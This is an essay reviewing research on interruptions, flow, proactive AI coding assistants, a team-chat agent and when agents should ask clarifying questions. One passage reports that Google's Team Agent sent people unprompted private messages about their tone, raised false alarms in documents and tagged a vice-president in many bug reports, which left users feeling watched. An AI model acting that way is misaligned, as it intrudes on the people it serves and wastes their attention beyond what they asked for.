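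Leroy and Glomb (2018) argue in *Tasks Interrupted* that the residue is worse when people expect to be short of time once they return. They recommend a "ready-to-resume" plan, in which people note where they stopped, what remains difficult and what to do next. In the University of Washington's *Task interrupted* (2018), Leroy says that even a minute spent on the plan is enough. A minute of planning is worthwhile before a meeting, but it makes little sense before a panel that takes ten seconds to dismiss.

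### Better moments reduce annoyance

The puzzle experiments suggested that an interruption does less harm at a breakpoint. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested this with ordinary computer tasks. They first had 25 people watch recordings of someone using a computer and mark where one step ended and the next began. They treated the boundaries most viewers agreed on as the best moments to interrupt, and the middle of a step as the worst. For someone correcting a document, for example, the best moment was just after a correction and the worst was during one.

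Sixteen students then corrected documents, summarized short films and searched for academic publications. In most trials, a news story filled the screen at the best, the worst or a random moment, and the student had to choose a headline for it immediately. Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best. (The paper's introduction calls this a 56% reduction, but the reduction from worst to best is about 36%.) Frustration was also higher at the worst moments, and students thought the software showed more respect for their task when it interrupted at a better moment.

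Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students returned to them. The software recorded events only to the nearest second, so it would have missed most of the delays that psychologists measure in the laboratory. Part of the annoyance may also have had little to do with breakpoints. In the film task, the worst moment was while the film was playing, so the news story covered the picture while the narration continued, and many students turned the sound down until they had dealt with the story. A small panel beside the film would have been less irritating at the same moment.

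### Do interruptions destroy flow?

People often object to interruptions because interruptions destroy flow, a state in which people are fully absorbed in an activity and enjoy it for its own sake. Their actions feel automatic, and they stop worrying about how the work reflects on them. Flow is most likely when the goal is clear, the person can see at once how they are doing, and the task suits their skill. *Detecting Affective Flow States of Knowledge Workers Using Physiological Sensors* (2020) adds that workers are more likely to experience flow if they have some control over what they do. It also treats flow as a matter of degree, and cites an earlier study in which the situation, rather than the person, explained 74% of the variation in workers' ratings of flow.

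Flow is hard to measure because only the person experiencing it can report it. Researchers usually ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I was in the zone". Some also look for traces of flow in heart rate and other bodily signals, or in records of computer use, but they have to check those traces against what people report. Asking during the activity interrupts it, while asking afterwards gives an overall impression that may leave out a few bad minutes.

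In *Single and Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, Conard and Marsh (2010) told 110 undergraduates to finish a 100-piece Hello Kitty jigsaw as quickly as possible. Some worked without interruption. The experimenter took others to another table to work on a word search, either for one four-minute session or for four one-minute sessions.

The uninterrupted students took 20.1 minutes to do the jigsaw, compared with 25.3 for those interrupted once and 26.1 for those interrupted four times, not counting time spent on the word search. Yet all three groups felt about equally "in the zone", with averages of 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9 out of 5. The paper's full title states that interruptions don't affect stress, pressure or flow.

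That overstates the results. The students with four interruptions found the process significantly more stressful than the uninterrupted ones (2.2 out of 5 against 1.6), although neither group found it very stressful. They also found it harder to get back into the flow of the puzzle than students with one interruption did. Everyone answered the main question about flow only once, after the whole experiment, so a student who lost the feeling four times and recovered it each time could truthfully answer 4 out of 5. The experiment is decent evidence that a few interruptions don't ruin the experience of an enjoyable task, but it can't show that students stayed in flow through each interruption.

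More recent work with employees suggests that the kind of interruption matters. The software engineers in *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow or Focused Work* (2023) reported periods of flow lasting from five minutes to three hours. They could stay in flow through quick or easy interruptions. One described answering a chat message and returning to flow almost immediately. The interruptions that ended flow were mostly unrelated to the work or required a longer shift of focus.

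*Simplicity and predictability* (2023) is an interview study of people who work through queues of similar tasks. Distractions such as e-mail notifications and visits from colleagues ended their flow, but most said they could get it back almost at once by resuming their usual rhythm. They also lost flow when a harder item turned up in the queue and they had to stop and find out what to do.

So by people's own accounts, a brief interruption usually doesn't destroy flow. The programmer is in a worse position than someone with a queue of similar forms, because she has no rhythm to return to and her progress isn't visible on the screen. Even so, the engineers' reports suggest that she might stay in flow if she dismissed the panel at once. Accepting the offer would be riskier, because reviewing a set of tests is the sort of longer shift that ended flow for the engineers.

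### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each researcher was timing.

| Study | What the researchers timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monk and colleagues | From the end of an interruption to the first click on the old task | 1.2 to 1.8 seconds |
| Mark and colleagues | A batch of emails, leaving out the interruptions | About 2 minutes shorter than without interruptions |
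| Conard and Marsh | A jigsaw, leaving out the interruptions | 5 to 6 minutes longer than without interruptions |
| Iqbal and Horvitz | From switching to e-mail to reopening an earlier program | 9.5 minutes |
| Mark's office study | From leaving a piece of work to resuming it, including other tasks | 23 minutes 15 seconds |

The two experiments that leave out the interruptions still have opposite results, probably because the tasks differ. People can write a shorter email, but they can't leave pieces out of a jigsaw. A batch of 12 short emails also has 11 breakpoints between emails, and a half-written reply stays on the screen, while someone doing a jigsaw has to remember which pieces they have already tried. Debugging is like the jigsaw in that people can't leave out parts of the work and have to remember what they have already tried.

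Subtracting the time spent on the interruption is the right way for a psychologist to measure recovery, but it gives too low a figure for someone deciding whether to let an assistant speak, because the user also spends time on the message. Including the four minutes of word search, students interrupted once took 29.3 minutes to finish the jigsaw, nearly 50% longer than the uninterrupted group.

Most of the experiments also required people to respond at once. This can exaggerate the harm, because they couldn't wait for a breakpoint. But the experiments can also understate the harm, because an experimenter sends people straight back to their task, whereas Iqbal and Horvitz's office workers were free to turn to their e-mail. An assistant's panel can appear in the middle of a step, like an experimenter's pop-up, but as in the office, nobody makes the user go back to the task afterwards.

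People's feelings about interruptions don't reliably reflect how much time they lose. The people answering emails felt more stressed but worked faster, while those doing the jigsaw worked much more slowly but were hardly bothered. Conard and Marsh suspect that their students didn't notice how much time they were losing, and point out that people who don't notice a problem won't try to avoid it. If a company asks users whether its assistant disturbs them, even those it has slowed down by a quarter might say no.

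### When interruptions help

*A Literature Review on Positive and Negative Effects of Interruptions* (Gross and von Kalben, 2023) argues that researchers have focused too much on harm. The benefits it reports from earlier work include faster performance on simple tasks, useful information, new ideas after time away from a problem, closer social ties and better awareness of what others are doing. The harms it lists include lost time, errors, stress, negative emotions, forgetting and disturbance to other people. The review categorizes these effects but doesn't compare their sizes, so it doesn't show whether the benefits usually outweigh the harms.

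The benefit for simple tasks seems to come from renewed effort. Conard and Marsh describe an earlier experiment in which people copying out numbers were slow on the first step after an interruption, but then worked faster than people who had not been interrupted. For the programmer, who may be stuck on a wrong assumption, a more interesting possibility is that an interruption prompts new ideas, though taking a walk would do this as well as the assistant's panel.

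Information is the benefit most relevant to an assistant. In the Gallup interview, Mark described 17 NASA engineers who designed a spacecraft together in one room and cut the design time from six months to nine hours. Mark thought one reason was that they caught each other's mistakes immediately and didn't have to redo the design. A gain that large must have had other causes too, but some of it came from people speaking up without being asked. An assistant's warning that the programmer is about to edit the wrong function would be this kind of interruption.

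Colleagues who share a room can also time their interruptions better. In Mark's office study, people who sat near their collaborators were interrupted more than others but worked longer on one thing before switching. Mark's explanation is that neighbours can hear when someone reaches a natural pause and hold their questions until then, so the questions arrive one after another.

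## Do unprompted AI suggestions help or hinder work?

The interruptions in most experiments, such as sums or questions about hot dogs, gave people nothing they could use in their work. An AI assistant's suggestion can help with the work, so it may be worth the time it takes. In two experiments, programmers got more done with an assistant that offered suggestions than with one that waited for questions. Studies outside the laboratory have mostly recorded which suggestions people opened or accepted, and what they said about them afterwards.

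### Programmers finished more work

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports the larger of the two experiments, with 65 students who could program in Python. In random order, each student spent 20 minutes coding with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with a proactive one, which could speak or act without being asked. Some tasks involved extending a small program, such as an online store, and others required an unfamiliar code library. Both assistants used GPT-4o.

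The proactive assistant read the student's code and posted suggestions in the chat panel. It normally waited until the student had been idle for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between batches. If the student ran the program and got an error, the assistant responded immediately. Each suggestion appeared as a one-sentence summary that the student could click to see the code.

There were three versions of the proactive assistant, and each student used one of them.

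| Version | Design | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Three suggestions at a time, at least 20 seconds apart | 18% | 90% |
| Preview | As basic, plus a button showing how a suggestion would change the student's code | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | Five suggestions at a time, as little as 5 seconds apart, with less guidance to the model | 11.6% | 47% |

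The tests automatically checked whether the students' code worked. All three increases were statistically significant, but they are too imprecise to show that one version helped more than another. The versions differed more clearly in popularity. Students who used the persistent version called it distracting and annoying, although they too got more done. In the jigsaw experiment, by contrast, interruptions slowed people down without bothering them much.

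The experiment doesn't show that unprompted suggestions caused the students' gains. The ordinary chat assistant couldn't see their code, so they had to paste it in and describe the problem, and one student preferred the proactive assistant because it had more context. An assistant that could read the code but waited for questions might have done just as well, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one. Students also requested some of the proactive assistant's help themselves, pressing a button for suggestions about twice on average with the basic version and three times with the preview version.

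The tasks also suited the assistant. Some told students to think of a new feature and to write tests, and both were among the eight kinds of suggestion the assistant could make. On the tasks where tests mattered most, 33% of programs written with the proactive assistant included them, compared with 13% of those written with ordinary chat. An offer to write tests helped these students with their assigned work, but it would be a separate job for the programmer looking for an extra cent.

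Still, some students' comments support the argument that people don't always know what to ask for. One wasn't sure what to ask the ordinary assistant, and another said the proactive one had raised problems they hadn't considered.

In the other experiment, from *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 participants each used three versions of a programming assistant in varying order. One version responded only to chat messages and comments in the code. Another had the same model and instructions but could also send messages or write code in the file unprompted. The full version, Codellaborator, added visible signs of what the assistant was doing, including its own cursor and a bubble announcing its next action. It also kept each exchange in a thread attached to the relevant code.

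People worked more efficiently with the proactive versions than with the one that waited to be prompted, but the unprompted help disrupted their workflow. Codellaborator disrupted them less and made them more aware of what the assistant was doing. It added both the signs and the threads, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The signs plausibly did, because a programmer who sees new code appear with no visible author has to stop and work out what changed.

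### The cost of checking code completions

The most familiar unprompted suggestions in programming are inline code completions. A tool such as GitHub Copilot predicts what the programmer is about to write and shows the prediction as faint text after the cursor. The programmer can accept it with a keystroke or easily dismiss it by typing on, but has to read it to know whether it is right.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) divided the work of programmers who used an AI assistant into 12 activities. Checking suggestions was one of the most time-consuming, along with writing prompts and editing code, according to a summary in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026). A first version of the study came out in 2022, so it is better evidence that checking takes time than of how much time it takes with current models.

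How much completions hinder a programmer overall also depends on how many she sees for each one she uses. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) reports this ratio for nine experienced developers at a research centre. At first, the developers' tool suggested code after every keystroke. Later, it waited for a fixed pause in typing of between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, depending on the day. Finally, it adjusted the pause to the developer's behaviour. Each period lasted at least two weeks.

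| When the tool made a suggestion | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Shown for each one accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every keystroke | 5,460 | 4.9% | 20.4 |
| After a fixed pause | 1,225 | 15.4% | 6.5 |
| After an adjusted pause | 1,032 | 18.6% | 5.4 |

Suppose a developer spends one second looking at each suggestion. For every completion she accepts, she would spend about 20 seconds looking at suggestions in the first period and five or six in the later ones. If an accepted completion saves her ten seconds of typing, she would lose about ten seconds per accepted completion in the first period and save four or five in the later ones.

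The adjustable pause worked as follows. Once a minute, a language model judged from the developer's recent activity whether she was writing new code or debugging. The tool then set the pause with this formula:

pause = base × (1 − K × S)

When a developer was writing new code, the tool's base pause before a suggestion was 1.1 seconds. The pause moved toward 0.8 seconds if she had accepted every suggestion in the past minute and toward 1.4 seconds if she had accepted none, changing by at most 0.1 seconds per minute. When she was debugging, the range was 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. A developer who rejected everything still got suggestions, about half a second later than one who accepted everything.

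Most of the improvement came from having any pause at all. Adjusting the pause added about three percentage points, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). That p-value overstates the certainty because the calculation treated every suggestion as independent, although all of them were shown to the same nine developers. Everyone also went through the three periods in the same order, so practice could explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it. In the first period, developers dismissed 8.3% of suggestions within 0.3 seconds, too quickly to have read them, presumably because they were still typing. With the adjusted pause, they dismissed only 0.3% that quickly.

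The same researchers also tried withholding some completions altogether, in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025). They trained a small model to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion, using signals such as typing speed, pauses and undo commands but not the code itself. If the predicted chance was 10% or less, the tool made no suggestion. Before they added this filter, developers accepted 18.4% of 2,319 suggestions. Afterwards, the filter blocked 768 of 2,190, and developers accepted 34.2% of the remaining 1,422.

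The filter alone can't have produced an increase this large. At the earlier rate, developers would have accepted about 403 of the 2,190 suggestions. If the filter had blocked only suggestions they didn't want, they would still have accepted those 403 out of the 1,422 they saw, or 28%. They accepted 486, or 34%. They may have been more willing to read suggestions once there were fewer of them, or they may have had more practice or easier work in the later period. Al Awad and colleagues compared the two periods without randomization. Their description of the participants also matches the one in the study of pauses, so the two studies probably aren't independent evidence.

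The filter's best predictor of whether a developer would accept a suggestion was whether they had recently accepted others. Developers who typed fast without pausing tended not to accept suggestions, possibly because they were absorbed in their work. But those who made heavy use of help functions and automatic fixes were also less likely to accept, and they may have been struggling. A filter that learns from acceptance could therefore withhold suggestions when someone is stuck. That would be a mistake if people with a hard problem want help and the suggestions so far haven't been good enough, but not if they want to be left alone.

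### After a commit and after a refusal

Code completions appear while someone is typing, but an assistant can choose between moments that are further apart for larger suggestions. Kuo and colleagues compared some of these moments in the daily work of 15 professional developers over five working days. They built a feature called ProAIDE for Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, where two of the researchers worked. ProAIDE offered ideas for improving code quality, and developers could open, dismiss or ignore each offer.

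ProAIDE made 229 offers. Of these, 155 came just after a commit, when a developer records a finished set of changes in the project's history. Developers opened 52% of them. Another 35 followed an instruction to the editor's AI that the software classified as unclear, and developers opened 46% of those. The remaining 39 came just after a developer rejected an edit by the AI. Developers opened only 31% of these and dismissed 62%.

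This fits the laboratory evidence for breakpoints, since a commit marks the end of a step. But the offers differed in more than timing. A developer who has just rejected an edit has already seen the AI fail at the task, and may not want more help from it at any moment. One participant compared the offers made after a rejected edit to advertising. After a commit, the editor offered to review the finished changes, a natural next step that developers who tried an early version had requested. A cleaner test of timing would make the same offer at different moments.

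Kuo and colleagues also timed how long developers took to use a suggestion after its code appeared in the chat. The average was 45.4 seconds for unprompted suggestions and 101.4 seconds for requested ones. The researchers interpret this difference as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand.

That conclusion is doubtful. Timing stopped when the developer pressed "Accept" or "Copy", so the averages leave out suggestions that developers read but didn't use, which are the ones that waste time. The suggestions also differed in kind. About 85% of the unprompted ones were changes that the editor could apply directly, compared with 58% of the requested ones, and the rest were example code that the developer had to adapt. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains some of the gap in time. People may also ask for help with harder problems than the ones an assistant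 finds for itself. Even if an unprompted suggestion does take less time to use than a requested one, it still takes time that the developer wouldn't have spent without it.

Two-thirds of the developers said the feature helped them finish tasks more quickly, but only 27% considered the suggestions reliable. One complained that the reviews summarized changes the developer had just made and presented the summary as suggestions. The researchers didn't collect code, for privacy reasons, so they couldn't check whether it had improved.

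### An assistant in the team chat

An AI suggestion in a group chat or shared document can interrupt the whole group, while one in a programmer's editor interrupts only the programmer. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) examines Team Agent, an assistant that Google developers introduced into more than 20 teams over five months. It could read the teams' chats and documents, report bugs, schedule meetings and send private messages, with or without a request. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, chosen to include both enthusiasts and critics.

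Some of the unprompted messages were useful. Team Agent suggested a meeting when a chat discussion had gone back and forth for too long. It asked two people dominating a 1,500-member channel to continue in a side thread. It told one engineer that their work had drifted from the team's plan. For another team, it found a bug in a way that one member thought no human would have tried.

The agent also treated every file as current. When an old version of a document differed from a new one, it left comments saying something was wrong. Developers on one team arrived in the morning to a series of notifications, opened the documents and found nothing to fix. On another team, the agent tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports. If ten people each spend a minute on a comment like this, the team loses ten minutes, though each person might call it a minor nuisance.

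In a group, even turning down an AI's offer can be awkward. Team Agent sometimes mistook a lively discussion for a conflict and offered to arrange a meeting between the people involved. One interviewee pointed out that someone then had to reject a meeting with a colleague, even though neither of them had wanted one.

Other effects had little to do with attention. When someone asked for help in the chat and the agent reacted, colleagues assumed the request was being handled and said nothing, even though the agent wasn't helping. The agent also sent people private messages about their tone, once in response to a sarcastic joke it had taken literally. Some people felt watched and moved sensitive conversations to channels without the agent. One thought the whole team might be using the chat less.

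People were more patient with these failures if they had chosen to try the agent than if they felt that someone had imposed it on them. Several compared the agent to a new employee, who would start with small tasks and get more freedom after doing them well. Qadri and colleagues recommend introducing such agents the same way, with a team allowing more unprompted actions as its trust grows. This is plausible, but they didn't compare a gradual introduction with a sudden one.

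The interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong in a group, but they are a weak guide to how often it does, because people may remember one embarrassing message better than ten they barely noticed. The researchers also didn't measure whether the teams got more or less done.

### While an agent is working

An interjection might disrupt users less while an AI agent carries out a long job, because they have handed over the task and have to wait. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of such agents, who found it hard to predict how long a job would take. Ten said they often watched the agent work, which could feel like a waste of time. Eleven said they switched to another work task, and seven said they looked at their phones or social media, sometimes for longer than they had intended.

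The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel next to the agent's chat. While the agent works, Sidecar lists decisions the agent has made without instructions from the user, and suggests ideas for later steps. Someone building a website to share out dishes for a potluck might see that the agent has chosen a formula for the number of dishes, or see a suggestion to record guests' allergies. The user can discuss these with Sidecar and draft a new instruction, but the agent doesn't receive it until the user sends it.

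Sixteen people did one task with Sidecar and another without it, spending about 15 minutes on each. Half built websites and half made short videos. They waited for the agent 119 times, typically for a little over a minute. Without Sidecar, they left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs. With it, they left during 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of the time in other tabs. They said that with Sidecar their attention was less fragmented, they made more progress while waiting, and they noticed gaps in their own instructions.

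They also reported more mental effort. Some of it was useful thinking about the task, but some went into working out how a suggestion related to what the agent was doing, which was hardest when the suggestion was about steps far in the future.

Time spent in the tab doesn't measure progress. Sidecar is part of that tab, so someone reading a useless suggestion in it counts as staying with the task. The people who left weren't always wasting time, either. One answered questions from a manager, and others caught up on e-mail. For them, the wait was a breakpoint in one task and a chance to work on another, so a suggestion about the first would have competed with the second. Other people may want a rest.

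Pu and colleagues argue that a suggestion may disrupt work less during a wait because the user isn't busy. This is reasonable, but they compared Sidecar with no suggestions, so their experiment doesn't show how much difference the timing makes.

### What makes a suggestion welcome

Good timing doesn't help if the suggestion is irrelevant to the user's goal. *CodingGenie* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025) illustrates this with an assistant that makes three suggestions at a time. In one example, a developer had to make a benchmark program run faster. None of the suggestions helped with that when the assistant had only the code, but all three did once it also had a description of the task. In another example, a school assignment, adding a description made no difference, but restricting the kinds of suggestion raised the number of relevant ones from one to three.

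These are demonstrations by the tool's designers, with no users and only three examples, but they show how a competent assistant can misjudge what a user wants. It is often hard to tell from someone's code what they want to do next. Nothing in the programmer's file states that customers are paying a cent too much. If she had typed that into a task description, the assistant might have offered a test that served her goal.

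The students in *Need Help?* also seem to have judged suggestions by how well they fit the task. They explicitly accepted 69 suggestions and rejected six. More than half of the accepted ones were for new features or pointed out hidden bugs, while five of the six rejected ones were for making the code more efficient or better organized. Chen and colleagues think this may be because the tasks rewarded code that worked. A developer cleaning up an old program might have made the opposite choices.

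The form of a suggestion matters too. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 people used a text editor with AI "partners" for a week. Each writer set up one or more partners, giving each a role (such as finding weak evidence), an event that might trigger a suggestion (such as a pause in typing), and a condition (such as a claim without an example). The condition was necessary because a writer who stops typing may be stuck for an idea, but may also be concentrating or rereading the last paragraph.

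The writers often ignored suggestions, even from AI partners they had designed themselves, because they didn't want to break their flow. When they did use suggestions, they used them to find ideas or check their own work. They found visually light suggestions that didn't tell them what to do less intrusive. A comment such as "This claim might need an example" leaves the decision with the writer more clearly than a rewritten sentence does.

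Other designers also made suggestions less prominent after watching people use early versions, in line with the case for an icon over a full panel. Pu and colleagues first built cards that appeared when a wait began and disappeared if nobody used them, but these drew too much attention, so the team replaced them with a few lines of text in a permanent panel. Developers who tried an early version of ProAIDE disliked a chat window that opened by itself and preferred a small notice near the cursor. Making suggestions less prominent isn't enough, though. The persistent assistant in *Need Help?* used the same one-line summaries as the popular version, and most students still didn't prefer it to ordinary chat.

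Speech is harder to make unobtrusive than text. A user can leave text collapsed in a corner of the screen, but hears a spoken sentence even at a bad moment. A voice assistant could instead play a short tone or show a light, then speak only after the user responds. Like the warnings in the laboratory experiments, this would give the user time to finish a thought. It would also add a second thing to notice, so it would make little sense for a two-second message.

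The last condition is that the user can ignore the suggestion without any trouble. A line in a panel is fairly easy to ignore, but an offer to arrange a meeting with a colleague isn't. Small demands on the user also add up. One developer in the JetBrains study found dismissing the notices annoying, and some of the students felt the buttons for accepting and deleting suggestions distracted them from the task. Students who used every version of the assistant in *Need Help?* wanted to control when it was on. Chen and colleagues hadn't allowed this because they wanted to observe how people used the suggestions.

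People who can ignore an assistant may stop reading it altogether. One member of a Google team learned early on not to trust Team Agent and began to ignore it, and would presumably have missed its useful messages too. A needless suggestion therefore hinders even someone who never opens it, because it makes them less likely to read the next one.

### Opened suggestions and finished work

Most of these studies are small and short. Apart from *Need Help?*, the studies that logged how people used suggestions each had 9 to 18 active participants, many of them volunteers who already used AI tools regularly. Several took place inside the companies that built the assistants. Such participants may be unusually patient with a new tool and unusually good at judging whether a suggestion is worth reading.

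Novelty could skew the results in either direction. The students used a proactive assistant for 20 minutes, the developers used ProAIDE for five days and the writers had a week. Curiosity may have led them to open suggestions that they would later have ignored. But some students disliked the proactive assistant because they were more used to ordinary chat, and that objection would fade. In the JetBrains study, the share of offers that people opened held steady over the five days, but the number of computers in use fell from 18 to 8. The share may have held steady partly because the people who liked the feature least stopped using it. Google's deployment lasted longer than the others, but eight of the 17 people interviewed had used the agent for a month or less.

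The larger problem is that opening or accepting a suggestion isn't the same as making progress. Students with the persistent assistant opened more suggestions per task than those with the basic version (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer of them into their code (2.1 against 3.1). The differences weren't statistically significant, but they show how a company that counted only openings could mistake distraction for interest. Copied or accepted code may also need correcting later, and an ignored suggestion may still have given someone an idea. Of these studies, only *Need Help?* reports how much working code people had at the end, and even there the researchers had set the goal. If the programmer looking for the extra cent accepts the offer of tests, the tool will log a success even if she never fixes the invoices.

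## When is a question from the assistant worth asking?

An assistant that can't tell what its user wants can either guess or ask. A question takes some of the user's attention immediately, but a wrong guess may take much more work to fix later. Whether to ask depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong, how serious the mistake would be, and how much effort the question takes to answer.

Suppose the programmer has found that her extra cent appears because the invoice rounds each item to a whole cent before adding them up. She asks an AI agent to make the printed total match the correct one. The agent could take the cent off one of the items or print a separate rounding line. The shop's accountant accepts only one of these, and the code doesn't show which. Answering a question about it would take her two minutes, including the time to get back to what she was doing. Dealing with a wrong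 guess would take her 30 minutes, because she would have to notice it, explain the rule and check a second version.

If the agent guesses wrong one time in four, she loses an average of 7.5 minutes when it guesses, so asking saves her 5.5 minutes. If it guesses wrong one time in 20, she loses an average of 1.5 minutes, so asking wastes half a minute. Asking and guessing take the same amount of her time on average when the chance of a wrong guess is 2 in 30, or one in 15.

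In practice, she may not know the answer and have to ask the accountant. If she is at lunch, the agent may wait an hour for a two-minute reply. The agent can also reduce the work a wrong guess causes by stating its assumption in its report and making the choice easy to change in the code. And it has to estimate the chance that it is wrong, which is also the hard part of deciding whether to speak at all.

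### The cost of one question

Researchers who test agents have mostly measured the burden on users by counting questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) object in *Ask Less, Ask Better* that counting gives necessary and pointless questions equal weight. They propose a measure in which the burden depends on the question.

It applies only to discretionary questions, meaning any request for the user's input that the agent could have left out. These include clarifications, confirmations and requests to respond to a suggestion. Questions that the company's rules require, such as checking a customer's identity, are free, but a message that combines a required question with an optional one counts as discretionary. Each discretionary message costs

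1 + reading effort + avoidability

A language model judge provides the ratings for the last two terms, reading effort and avoidability. It rates how easy the message is to understand and answer from 0 to 20, and reading effort is 1 minus one-twentieth of that rating. It also rates the question's value from 0 to 10, and avoidability is 1 minus one-tenth of that rating. A question has high value only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. The judge's input includes the conversation up to the question but not the reply, so a sensible question doesn't get a lower rating because its answer turned out not to matter.

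Here are two questions that an agent might ask a customer who wants to exchange an item, with illustrative ratings.

| Question | Ease of reading | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you accept this replacement? (Only the customer can decide.) | 16 out of 20 | 8 out of 10 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Is this the order you mean? (The customer has only one.) | 18 out of 20 | 1 out of 10 | 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.0 |

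The second question is easier to read but costs more, because the agent could have answered it without the customer.

To test whether the cost matches people's impressions, Zhang and colleagues had two professional annotators compare pairs of transcripts. In the 60 pairs where both conversations contained the same number of questions, the annotators found the higher-cost conversation more tiring 75% of the time, leaving out ties. Avoidability accounted for nearly all of this agreement. On its own it matched the annotators 74% of the time, compared with 57% for reading effort, which is little better than chance. But the paired conversations hardly differed in reading effort, so this result doesn't show that it is unimportant.

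The annotators read finished transcripts and weren't being interrupted themselves. The formula also doesn't account for timing, so it gives a question the same weight at a breakpoint as in the middle of a step. Its results can be used to rank two agents, but they aren't in minutes, so they can't replace the two minutes in the example above.

### A limit on questions

Zhang and colleagues then gave agents a budget of one, two or three optional questions per task. Once an agent had used them all, the system blocked further questions and told it to carry on with the information it had.

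The researchers tested eight language models in four customer service domains: retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another language model played the customers, opening with a vague request such as "Find me milks & creams" and revealing dietary needs, package size or a price limit only when asked. Without a budget for questions, the tested models asked an average of 2.8 discretionary questions per task. The table gives averages over all the models and domains. Task reward is the benchmark's score, from 0 to 100, for how well the job turned out.

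| Questions allowed | Saving in attention cost | Task reward | Share of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35.4 | 0% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 80% |
| No limit | 0% | 49.4 | 100% |

With budgets of one to three questions, the agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned without a limit. An agent that asked nothing would have kept 72%, so the last column is the fairer measure. By that measure, agents limited to one question lost half the benefit of asking.

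The budgets still make sense for many users because later questions added less reward. Questions beyond the third added 1.8 points per unit of attention cost, about half the average for all questions. A user who would give up two points of reward to avoid one unit of attention cost is better off with the limit. Instructing the agents to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by only 16%.

The right budget varies by task and model. In online shopping, a budget of one message kept 93% of the gain, because an agent can ask about size, colour and price together. In the other domains it kept between 20% and 35%. Counting messages is also an imperfect way to limit questions, since about 58% of the messages agents sent under a budget contained more than one. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while the much newer GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained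 31.9. A tight limit would therefore lower GPT-6 Astra's score far more than GPT-4.1's, which would drop only a little.

### Checking a question before asking it

A budget doesn't stop an agent from using its only question to ask for something the user has already said, so Zhang and colleagues added memory-guided review. Before the agent sends a question, the same model checks it against a record of everything the user has said, a summary of the task, and links to the evidence behind that summary. The model can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it if the answer is already known or easy to look up.

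With the same budgets, the review cut attention cost by a further 13% and lowered the reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge had rated 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those rated 8 or above. Without the memory, the review removed useful and useless questions at about the same rate.

Even with the memory, the review blocked some questions that the agent should have asked. In online shopping, it sometimes treated the options listed on a product page as the shopper's preferences, though a list of waist sizes doesn't show which one the shopper wears. When Zhang and colleagues required the review to give a specific reason for each block, three models together gained 5.2 points on those tasks. Even agents with no limit discovered only 31% of what the shoppers wanted, so on these tasks failing to ask necessary questions did more harm than asking unnecessary ones.

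All the customers were simulated, and their behavior affected the results. With a budget of one question, the review raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points when customers disclosed only what they were asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions, under which agents needed fewer questions. Nobody knows which is closer to how real customers behave. Simulated customers also reply immediately, never get annoyed, and have no other work to return to.

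### Models that keep asking

An assistant that asks too many questions can waste as much of a user's time as one that asks the wrong ones. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a benchmark called RegretBench. The assistant gets an ambiguous question, such as one about a contestant who could be either of two people, and can ask a simulated user up to five questions before answering. It scores 1 point for identifying what the user meant, and loses points for the text it produces and for questions that don't help. Its regret is the gap between its score and the score of a reference strategy that plans its questions using the benchmark's list of possible meanings.

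GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both reached the right meaning about 79% of the time, but GPT 4.1 averaged 1.2 turns of questioning and scored 0.66, while Llama 4 Scout averaged 2.1 turns and scored 0.44. K2Think V2 asked questions for the most turns, 4.1 on average, but reached the right meaning less often (74%) and scored −4.24.

That last score exaggerates the harm of asking, because most of K2Think V2's loss came from length. It took about three and a half times as many turns as GPT 4.1 but produced about 40 times as much chargeable text. The comparison between GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout is better evidence that extra questions can be useless. Asking almost no questions was worse still. A related model, K2-V2, did this and found the right meaning only 39% of the time.

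Asking more questions also did little to make up for poor answers. When the simulated user gave vague replies, one version of Qwen 3.5 Flash asked nearly twice as much (2.0 turns instead of 1.1), yet its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. If real users behave the same way, this matters most when they are busy, because they are then likely to give short, vague replies.

### The first minutes of a long task

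A question can save only the work the agent hasn't yet done. If the agent in the invoice example asks about the rounding line after 20 minutes of building the wrong version, most of the rework is already unavoidable. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal, not calendar, quarters.

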